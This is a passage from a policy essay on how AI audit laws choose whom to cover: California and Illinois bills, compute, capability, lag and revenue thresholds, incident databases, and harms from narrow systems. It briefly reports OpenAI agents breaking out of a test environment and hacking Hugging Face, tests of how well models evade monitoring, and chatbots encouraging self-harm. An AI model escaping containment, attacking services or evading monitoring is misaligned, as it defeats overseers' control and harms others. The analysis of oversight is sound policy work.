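California faced this problem in 2025 with SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". The bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and required them to disclose their use of such systems. Governor Newsom vetoed it. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) reports that he called the restrictions "overly broad" and thought forthcoming privacy regulations already "partially covered" some of the uses. Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act* quotes his complaint that the disclosure rules would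 apply to "the most innocuous tools", such as basic scheduling software. State senator Steven Choi had asked for the veto on similar grounds, objecting in *Veto Request* (2025) that the bill covered businesses of every size and even low-risk applications.

SB 7 did not require audits, but an audit requirement with the same scope would have the same problem and cost each business much more. Even Raji and colleagues, who want more outside oversight, criticise the term "automated decision system" as so broad and context-dependent that it gives an auditor little guidance on what to examine.

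Mowshowitz predicted in 2024 that rules based on use would burden everyone. A developer under SB 1047 would have had to show that its model was safe to release in general, but a use-based law makes every deployer responsible for a growing list of things its AI must and must not do. This could be worse for small companies than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed partly to protect innovation.

Legislators can narrow the scope by naming the decisions that matter. California did so when Newsom signed SB 947, a year after he vetoed SB 7. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), the law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision with other relevant information. Tobey, Carr and Atleson add in *California Leads the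 Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026) that the employer must then notify the worker and, on request, describe the data behind the decision.

A scheduling tool now falls outside these duties unless the employer uses it to punish or dismiss someone. Some hard cases remain, such as a manager who reads every recommendation but follows 98% of them. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and potential penalties. Even so, the bill suggests that legislators don't need a perfect definition of "deployed AI", since they can list particular decisions in a law and add to the list later.

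### Why Newsom signed SB 53

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a frontier law with a compute threshold. Two weeks later he vetoed SB 7, which would have regulated how employers use AI. These decisions fit poorly with his earlier objection to judging AI by the size of the model.

Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, did not mention the threshold. He credited the expert report with providing a roadmap that balanced innovation with public safety, and stressed that the law leaves room for companies to report incidents under a federal system instead. In the press release *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025), the report's three leaders said that the law moved towards the principles of transparency and "trust but verify" that they had recommended.

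The stated difference is mostly about what each bill requires of developers. SB 53 relies on disclosure and is much narrower than SB 1047, and a crude threshold does less damage when it triggers only light duties. This explanation is reasonable, though Mowshowitz had described SB 1047 as mostly a requirement to have, publish and follow a safety policy. It also doesn't answer the false-comfort argument, since SB 53 does nothing about small models or risky uses.

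Some people never believed that model size was Newsom's real concern. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, blamed lobbying for the 2024 veto. Piper also saw good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, such as keeping it easy for startups to enter the market. The SB 7 veto fits the suspicion about Newsom's motives but doesn't prove it, because he had a plausible complaint about that bill's breadth. He had also signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the month before the 2024 veto. His motives don't affect whether the argument in the 2024 veto message is right.

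The expert report makes a better case for using both kinds of law. It recommends choosing a threshold to match the purpose of the regulation, and includes the type of use among the options. By that reasoning, a compute threshold might suit a law on catastrophic risk but be useless for a law on discrimination.

California's new registry of AI auditors, created by SB 813 and AB 1405, could serve both kinds of law. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. That could apply to a frontier developer's safety procedures or to an employer's dismissal software, but other laws will have to determine who needs an audit. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills, fearing that California's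 standards would diverge from national and international ones. OpenAI supported them while urging Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, which would again tie the duty to the model.

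## Whether compute, capability or revenue thresholds pick out the dangerous models

OpenAI wants capability-based rules, but the US state laws on frontier AI select companies by training compute and revenue. Neither measures danger. Legislators use them because they can be counted, while there is no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe. The thresholds are therefore useful only to the extent that they correlate with danger, and for compute that correlation has weakened a lot since the first laws relied on it.

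### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute only to decide which models to look at, and should use better evidence to decide what the developer must then do.

Training compute is linked to risk through several steps, each of which holds only on average. Scaling laws describe how a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls predictably as training compute increases. Models with a lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can give attackers more help, and their failures matter more because people use them more widely and rely on them more heavily.

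The practical advantages of a compute threshold are easier to defend. Regulators can get the compute figure early, and an outside party, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can check it without learning how the model works. Compute also costs more in proportion to use, so the threshold tends to spare small companies.

Thresholds based on company size are easier to evade than those based on training compute. A developer that cuts its training compute to stay below a threshold will generally end up with a weaker, less worrying model. But a company can make itself look smaller by, for instance, moving a project into a new subsidiary, which is why the state laws count the revenue of affiliates.

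A threshold works best as a first filter that selects models for closer testing. Suppose a low threshold catches 40 models, including all five dangerous ones, and quick tests then clear the other 35. A higher threshold catches ten models, three of them dangerous. The regulator saves 30 rounds of testing but never tests the other two dangerous models. The first filter should therefore be set fairly low, because later tests can clear safe models that it catches but can't find dangerous ones that it misses.

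The Illinois law has no quick test between the threshold and the yearly audit. An audit is a form of scrutiny, so requiring one fits the general aim of Heim and Koessler's proposal. But when the first step is expensive, legislators have a good reason to set the threshold high, and the dangerous models that fall below it then matter more.

### Counting the operations

For a chatbot model, a simple rule gives a good estimate of the compute used in the main training run:

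FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token (a word or part of a word), the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is 63% of the EU threshold of 10^25. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the EU threshold but well under the 10^26 in the US state laws.

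The EU's presumption of systemic risk covers the larger of two models in Meta's Llama 3 family, released in 2024, but not the smaller, though Meta built both in much the same way. Meta could have brought the smaller model over the compute threshold by training it on 24 trillion tokens.

The formula doesn't depend on what the tokens contain. Training a model on 15 trillion tokens of recipes takes as many operations as training one of the same size on 15 trillion tokens of virology papers.

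Some models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts toward training compute. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly half as many as the 70-billion-parameter Llama model needed.

### Smaller models that do more

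Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed compute threshold would soon be out of date. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023 that much smaller models outperformed a year later. By the formula above, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Llama 3 8B, one of the models that outperformed it, took about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as many.

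Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised relevant problems but had overlooked that a threshold is meant to be a first filter, which can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a final decision. They also expected the link between compute and risk to shift gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust the threshold.

The compute needed to reach a given capability may be falling too fast for legislators to keep up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that training methods become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained this year with 10^26 operations by using about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. That second model would also fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

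If that were the only change, regulators could lower the threshold from time to time. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argued in October 2025 that a harder problem was that developers had changed how they use compute. When EU officials drafted the AI Act, 90–99% of training compute went into pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now get large gains from other stages, and an operation in one stage can improve a model far more than an operation in another.

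Their main example is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems at length before it answers. They compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model they believe OpenAI built on it. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard competition mathematics. The same amount of further pretraining would have barely raised these scores.

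DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, improved even more, from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition, after additional training that took about a fifth of the compute used to train V3. This raised the total training compute from 3.3 × 10^24 to about 4 × 10^24 operations, still less than half the EU threshold.

Heim and Koessler knew that improvements after pretraining could be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more compute. They still advised regulators to count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning used so little compute that including it would make little difference. The growth of reasoning training has since made that advice worse. According to the Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers, developers were multiplying the compute for reasoning training by about ten every three to five months. They couldn't have kept that up for long, since even the slower rate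 means a 250-fold increase in a year, but reasoning training could become a large share of the total even if its growth soon slowed.

Developers can also use compute in ways that the usual count leaves out altogether:

- In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance for 3% of the compute. Regulators typically count the student's training and ignore the teacher's.
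- Developers use models to write training text for other models. For Microsoft's phi-4, this took about a quarter of the pretraining budget, though that is an unusually high share. The EU counts such compute, while the 2023 US executive order did not.
- Reward models grade a new model's answers during training. A developer may generate millions of answers to build one, and none of this enters the total.

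Finally, no way of counting training compute can reflect the abilities a model gains when someone connects it to tools. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a Claude model a much better programmer by giving it access to files and other software, without any further training.

The writers still thought compute thresholds could at least identify which models deserve a closer look, because they expected frontier capabilities to keep appearing where companies used the most compute. Information that Anthropic published fourteen months later makes even this use doubtful.

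### Frontier models below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, added that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that public estimates had typically been too high. An Anthropic employee then clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*. So the models aren't below the threshold merely because Anthropic left out those stages.

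Kaplan didn't say which models he meant. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, guessed that several Claude Opus models fell below the 10^26 threshold and that the larger Mythos and Fable models exceeded it. If he's right, the threshold still covers Anthropic's best models but misses others that are nearly as good. It also covers OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest compute estimate in Epoch AI's database, about 9.4 × 10^26, according to Our World in Data.

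Compute still matters despite the disclosure, since a developer with better methods can build a better model by using more compute. But two models of similar ability can now differ several-fold in training compute, and the state laws set their threshold in the middle of that range.

The legal effect of crossing a threshold depends on whether a duty applies to the company or to the individual model. According to the law firm Davis Polk, California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. One training run above 10^26 operations is enough, and the company remains a frontier developer even if its next model is smaller. However, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that most of SB 53's requirements apply only when both the company and the model cross their thresholds.

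Because the Illinois definitions closely match California's, the same split affects audits. The table uses the hypothetical example of a company with more than $500 million in revenue that releases a near-frontier model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations.

| Duty | If the company has trained another model above 10^26 | If it never has |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent audit (Illinois) | Yes | No |
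| Published safety framework | Yes, but the law doesn't require it to cover this model | No |
| Public report when the model comes out (California) | No | No |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Only for incidents with its frontier models | No |

In the first case, the auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework. If the framework covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the auditor could do this perfectly without looking at the new model. A careful company would probably apply its framework to everything it releases, but coverage would then depend on the company's goodwill.

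The second case is worse because a company with $5 billion in revenue could keep every model at 9 × 10^25 operations and have no obligations under these laws. It could do this without trying to evade them, simply by using efficient methods. Heim and Koessler's claim that a developer can't stay below a threshold without losing capability is true only if the methods stay the same.

The laws close part of this gap by counting the compute used in later training toward the original model's total. A developer that trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then releases two updates that each add 2 × 10^25 crosses the threshold with the second update. Distillation is a harder case because the student is a new model, not a modified version of its teacher.

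Outsiders would also struggle to notice a model that should have been covered. Cloud companies may be able to verify training compute, as Heim and Koessler proposed, but researchers who estimated Claude's compute from public information often overestimated it. A state agency with only public information would have to ask the developer.

Even when a company and its model are above both thresholds, an incident can fall outside a law's reporting rules. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). So better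 thresholds for companies and models wouldn't by themselves fix a narrow definition of harm.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting in 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the decisions California makes in implementing the law. Anthropic's disclosure makes the 10^26 threshold an obvious candidate for revision.

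### Models that design biology

In his veto message, Newsom warned about small, specialised models but didn't name any. The most plausible candidates are models trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use them to predict what a mutation does or to design new proteins, and the worry is that someone could use one to design a more dangerous virus or toxin.

Models trained mainly on biological sequence data need much less compute than chatbots, so the 2023 US executive order set a separate reporting threshold for them of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the state frontier laws have no similar threshold.

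A month after the revocation, the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released Evo 2. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. That is 22 times the old biological threshold, about a fifth of the EU's and about 2% of the one in the state laws. The Illinois law would not cover Evo 2 even if its compute threshold were much lower, because it applies only to general-purpose models. It also exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from audits.

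Nobody has shown that Evo 2 is dangerous, and Arc left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data as a precaution. But that choice also suggests that, for biology, the content of the training data is a better trigger for an audit than the amount of compute. A model trained with 10^22 operations on dangerous viruses might well be more worrying than one trained with 10^24 on plant genomes, yet a threshold of 10^23 would cover only the second.

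A lower threshold would also cover university labs and medical researchers. Even the lightest frontier audit costs $300,000 or more, which could be as much as they would spend on employing several researchers. Heim and Koessler suggested leaving specialised models with low compute to other regulations. That is reasonable if those regulations exist, but Newsom's objection still applies until they do.

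### How many models cross each threshold

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as chips get cheaper and companies spend more. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They expected each year to add more models than the year before. In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models above the lower threshold and only two with estimates above the higher one.

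A legal analysis on JD Supra cites a similar projection of around 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

These forecasts are hard to check against today's models. Epoch AI's database has 1,102 notable models, but about half, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute figure, according to Our World in Data. The missing figures make any count too low. But Kaplan's remark that public estimates for Claude were too high suggests that some models counted as above 10^26 may not be. The number of models above that threshold could therefore grow more slowly than forecast, while the number of highly capable models grows faster.

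Under the Illinois law, each large frontier developer has one audit a year, so the number of companies matters more than the number of models. Five companies with 40 models each would need five audits a year, though each audit would have much more to cover. The EU attaches its duties to each model, so a large increase in the number of models would strain its system sooner.

Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which is steady enough for a regulator to plan around.

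With GPT-6 Astra at 9.4 × 10^26, this moving threshold would now be 9.4 × 10^25, almost the same as the figure in the state laws, so it would cover efficient Claude models little better than those laws do. Next year it would probably do worse. Our World in Data estimates that training compute grows about 4.3-fold a year, which would raise the threshold to about 4 × 10^26 and exclude many more capable models. Raising the threshold keeps the workload manageable, but efficiency gains are a reason to lower it.

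### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the developer built the model. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the duty applies whether training took 10^24 operations or 10^27.

To set a general threshold of this kind, a regulator needs a common scale, although developers report results on different tests and models soon get nearly everything right on the older ones. Ho and colleagues built a scale that copes with both problems. They give each model a capability score C and each test a difficulty D on the same scale, and predict the model's result as

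1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply results on that test improve with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty gets half the questions right. With a = 1, a model two points above the difficulty gets about 88%.

Because all the scores are on one scale, two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Suppose model A took only an easy test, model C took only a hard one, and model B took both. B's results show how much harder the second test is, so A and C can be compared. The method makes no assumption about training compute, so it can reveal an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss.

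General capability is still only a proxy for danger. A model might score highly because it is excellent at mathematics and law, yet do poorly on questions about pathogens. Evo 2, a biological model, can't answer exam questions in English, so a general capability test would miss any danger it poses. Tests of particular dangerous abilities measure more directly what legislators care about, but they need specialists and sometimes secret material, and they cost far more than a public benchmark.

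The more basic problem is that capability tests can only be run once a model exists, which is why Heim and Koessler excluded them from the first filter. By the time the developer knows the result, its staff may already be using the model, and someone may have stolen it. This delay matters less for a yearly audit of the company than for a rule about security during training, because an auditor who arrives in March can still examine a model that crossed the threshold in January.

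A capability threshold also requires someone to test models that might turn out to be below it. If the developer runs the tests, it has a reason not to try very hard, because a half-hearted test can make a capable model look weak. The number of operations in a training run doesn't depend on how hard anyone tests the model.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set limits based on pretraining loss, which they know before the later stages of training begin. They would promise not to cross these limits until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He intended the limits to pace development, not to decide who needs an audit, but a legislature could also use pretraining loss to trigger audits.

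Anthropic's data suggest that pretraining loss would be a poor threshold. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's own capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Companies also measure loss on different texts, so their figures can't always be compared. Kaplan praised loss as a research tool but objected to using it alone as a limit, partly because developers might respond with more reinforcement learning, which could create its own safety problems.

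Kaplan's alternative is to place independent evaluators inside the companies and test what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors. These tests are much more closely tied to the dangers that worry supporters of frontier audits. But the approach would be hard to write into a statute as a single number, and it depends on evaluators already being inside the companies, when the purpose of a trigger is to decide where to send them.

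### A fixed lag behind the best model

Brundage and colleagues' definition includes any general-purpose model up to a year behind the state of the art, so its capability threshold moves as the best models improve. Using it doesn't require deciding which score is dangerous, and it stays up to date without new legislation.

The length of the lag affects which models are included. In October 2026, Epoch AI found in its *Data Insights* that GLM-5.3, the best model that anyone can download, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If its general capabilities trail by about the same amount, a one-year lag would include GLM-5.3, but a three-month lag would not.

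A moving threshold also exempts older models from audits as the field advances. A model that gives useful help with a weapon in 2026 will give the same help in 2028, but by then it will probably be more than a year behind the frontier and nobody will have to audit it. This makes sense if defences improve in the meantime. For example, software companies can use newer models to find and fix the weaknesses that the older one could exploit. It makes less sense for biological weapons, because vaccines and protective equipment improve much more slowly.

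A lag can also include too many companies. If progress stopped, after a year every company that caught up would count as a frontier developer, even if the best model was harmless. A lag measures how close a model is to the best one, and Brundage and colleagues chose it because they expect new dangers to appear first in the leading models. It seems to work well for finding unfamiliar risks but poorly for tracking known ones.

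### Revenue and research spending

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed making characteristics of the company, rather than the model, the main trigger for regulation. A large frontier AI developer would have duties because of the kind of company it is, much as a large bank does. They suggested the company's total spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. Singer and colleagues note that Ball has since joined OpenAI.

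Part of their argument is that many of the risks come from the company's conduct rather than from any one model. Poor security can expose every model a company has, and its staff may use unreleased models in ways no one outside knows about. A regulator also wouldn't need to decide how to count distillation, synthetic data or reward models, because the company has to pay for all of them. The Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers also suggested regulating organisations as one way round the problems with compute thresholds.

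Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, the company would pass a spending threshold of $1 billion a year in under ten days, regardless of whether a particular Claude model used 6 × 10^25 operations or 3 × 10^26.

In 2023, however, the same company spent only $433 million on computing and infrastructure while building some of the leading models of the time. Depending on what it spent on salaries and other research, a $1 billion trigger might have missed it. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3 at under $6 million, though that excludes earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. A trigger based on a company's total spending may therefore miss efficient newcomers, just as a compute trigger does.

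Revenue, which the state laws use, is less closely tied to danger than spending is. A company can build a powerful model before it sells anything. In 2025 Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised billions of dollars without selling a product. It could have trained a model far above 10^26 operations and still not have counted as a large frontier developer. The laws also use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue jumps from $100 million in 2027 to $3 billion in 2028 would not need an Illinois audit until 2029.

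Revenue is still useful for deciding who can afford an audit, but that is separate from who is dangerous. A revenue threshold alone would include supermarkets and oil companies, so legislators have to pair it with a criterion that identifies AI developers. Research spending needs a careful definition for a similar reason. A carmaker might spend $2 billion a year on self-driving software, and a drug company might spend as much on AI for chemistry, without either training a general-purpose model. Both could be dangerous in their own ways, but an auditor of frontier models would be the wrong person to check them.

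A company-based trigger also doesn't settle which models the auditor should examine. If Illinois replaced its compute threshold with one for research spending but kept the rest of the statute, Anthropic would certainly need an audit every year, but the framework that the auditor checks could still leave out every model trained with less than 10^26 operations. To prevent this, legislators would have to require the framework to cover all of the company's highly capable models, including those it uses only internally, and they would need some measure of capability to identify them.

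## Where the recorded harms come from

Even a perfect threshold for frontier developers would miss benefit-fraud scores, hiring filters and the other ordinary systems that critics blame for most of the harm AI does. Counting the harms can partly test that claim, and several organisations have tried to do so.

Figures from AI incident databases no longer clearly support critics of frontier-only audits, because fake videos, cloned voices and chatbots now account for most new entries. But the number of entries is a poor measure of harm, because some of the cases that hurt the most people appear as a single entry and many errors are never recorded.

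### Four sources, two collections

The AI Incident Database records cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. People submit news reports, and human editors check that AI was involved and merge reports of the same event. The database has 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It has fewer than 100 for each year before 2022.

The OECD runs a largely automatic monitor. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (where AI led to harm), hazards (where it plausibly could have) and unrelated news. The monitor recorded an average of 326 incidents a month in the six months to January 2026, about eleven times the other database's rate for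 2025.

Much of that difference may be duplication, since the monitor tends to count articles that appear more than four days after an event as separate incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, and three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem.

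The other two sources add no incidents of their own. Stanford's annual AI Index reprints figures from both collections. The MIT tracker uses a language model to sort 1,600 entries from the AI Incident Database by cause, risk and severity, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The severity scale covers 13 types of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that the scale rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as lost jobs.

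When all four sources show a rise, then, they provide two pieces of evidence at most, and both come from the news.

### Which systems appear in them

Before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems most often recorded in the AI Incident Database. Since then, incidents with deepfake video (realistic fake footage of real people) have outnumbered all three combined (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, TIME). Reports of discrimination fell in 2025.

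The news site Cybernews counted 346 AI incidents in 2025, of which 179 involved fake audio, video or images, according to TechRound. Another 25 were frauds without deepfakes, so deepfakes and fraud made up 59% of the total. The MIT AI Risk Initiative attributes about half of reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images.

Most of these incidents are neither the biased decisions that critics emphasise nor the catastrophes that the frontier laws address, which is awkward for both sides of the audit debate. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, only 35% of incidents involved uses that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, and another 3% involved uses it prohibits. An audit trigger based on the Act's list of high-risk uses would therefore have missed more than 60% of the recorded incidents. Nor would scammers who clone people's voices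 commission audits themselves.

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded by hand 499 incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them, more than any other cause, and most of the people harmed were not users of the system. An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI had instead found mostly accidental harm to users. Li and colleagues think the difference comes from the kind of AI. However, when a report didn't make clear whether any harm had occurred, they coded the worst case, so their figures include some harms that may never have happened.

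None of these studies separates frontier models from the rest. The AI Incident Database has fields for the developer and the deployer, but the news reports often don't identify them. Booth found that large AI companies were the developers most often named, but that the developer was unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023. A victim of a fake investment video knows it appeared on Facebook, but usually not which model made it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, did not record who had built or deployed the systems.

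Chatbots are the exception, because users know which one they were talking to. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 11 incidents concerning chatbots and self-harm, violence or delusion in the latest batch of additions to the AI Incident Database. At least eight involve ChatGPT.

### Why the counts mislead

An incident enters either collection only if a journalist covers it and someone then looks for it. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, so those submitters' interests can change the totals a lot.

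The latest batch, which covers May to July 2026, has 148 incidents. In the two groups closest to the critics' concerns, eight incidents involve public bodies, civil rights and automated decisions by institutions, and five involve jobs, prices and profiling. At least 15 concern Kosovo, which has about 1.6 million people, because Atherton, an editor of the database, saw reports of manipulated videos around an election there and searched for older ones. Atherton warns against treating any of these groupings as a measure of how often harm occurs.

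Incidents can also be added to the database years after they happen. One of the eight, a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, was added almost five years later. Rising totals partly reflect these late additions and growing press interest in AI. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

A more serious problem is that each entry counts as one incident, however many people it affected. In the same batch, one incident is a scam that used an AI-generated picture of a lost puppy to demand a vet's fee from a couple in Florida, and another is the messaging service Discord wrongly banning more than 8,000 users. The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, which harmed tens of thousands of families, is also a single incident.

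Some harms are never recorded as incidents. If a hospital's software fails to raise an alarm, the patient may never learn that software was involved. A rejected job applicant can't see the other applicants' scores. Hidden errors like these are typical of narrow systems that make predictions about people, so the databases probably understate the critics' case.

They also understate harm from chatbots, because conversations are private. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 matching incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025 when they looked for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They then estimated the true number of such conversations in the US:

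- OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
- Applying that share to all US chatbot users gave about 12 million such conversations in 2025.
- OpenAI had also tested how often its models responded badly in such conversations. Applying those rates gave about 4 million conversations with a bad response.

That is more than 300,000 times the number of incidents, though the estimate is probably too high. OpenAI measured bad responses in "challenging" conversations, and its models may do better in ordinary ones. A bad response also doesn't mean anyone was harmed. But even if the estimate were 100 times too high, the database would still be missing nearly all cases.

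The same calculation shows that the count can rise without the product getting worse. Between 2024 and 2025, the estimated number of bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the number of conversations tripled, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to a third.

Individual cases are better evidence than counts this unreliable. Investigators, courts or researchers have examined some cases closely enough to say how many people were affected and who could have prevented the harm.

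### Narrow systems

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters between about 2005 and 2019, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Officials could demand a whole year's childcare benefit back over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, which left some families with debts of tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

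From 2013 the tax authority used a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud and sent the highest scores to an official for checking. Amnesty International's 2021 investigation found that the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor and that the official received no explanation for a high score. The 40,000 cases can't all be attributed to AI, because some of the worst-hit families came under suspicion through investigations that officials had started themselves, and the repayment rules didn't come from the model. The authority built and used the model, so it could have prevented the discrimination by removing one variable, but only a change in the rules could have prevented the ruinous debts.

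Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches involve far fewer people. The American Civil Liberties Union, whose tally Mengesha and colleagues cite, has found more than a dozen in the US. In the first publicly known case, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours for a shoplifting he did not commit. The software had matched his driving-licence photo to a blurry image from a shop camera. The police could have prevented this by looking for other evidence before arresting him. In 2024, Detroit agreed to stop making arrests based on a facial recognition match alone.

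The health-care algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in *Science* in 2019 made a silent error on a much larger scale. Hospitals used it to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, assuming that sicker people cost more. But US hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients received lower scores. At the hospital the researchers studied, 17.7% of the patients the algorithm selected automatically were Black. If it had selected patients by how sick they were, 46.5% would have been Black.

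Obermeyer and colleagues cite an industry estimate that tools of this kind cover about 200 million people in the US each year. The estimate includes everyone scored, including by other companies' products, but nobody knows how many patients missed out on care. The developer could have fixed the problem by predicting illness instead of cost. When the researchers tried a version of this with the company, the bias fell by 84%. No patient could have discovered the bias, because finding it took the scores and medical records of nearly 50,000 people.

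The US software company Epic sold hundreds of hospitals a model that was supposed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in 2021. The model raised no alarm for 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, yet it raised alarms in 18% of all stays. Doctors noticed many of the missed cases themselves, so 1,709 is not the number of patients injured. Epic could have published independent tests before selling the model widely, and each hospital could have checked it against its own records.

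All these systems were tiny compared with a frontier model. Suppose a developer trains a hospital model with 100 parameters by going through a million patient records 1,000 times. That takes 6 × 100 × 10^6 × 10^3 = 6 × 10^11 operations by the usual formula, less than a ten-trillionth of the EU threshold. Facial recognition models need much more but are still far below any frontier threshold. A threshold low enough to cover such systems would also cover almost every statistical model in use.

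### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed about ten times as many people as the Dutch scandal, but it is debatable whether it involved AI.

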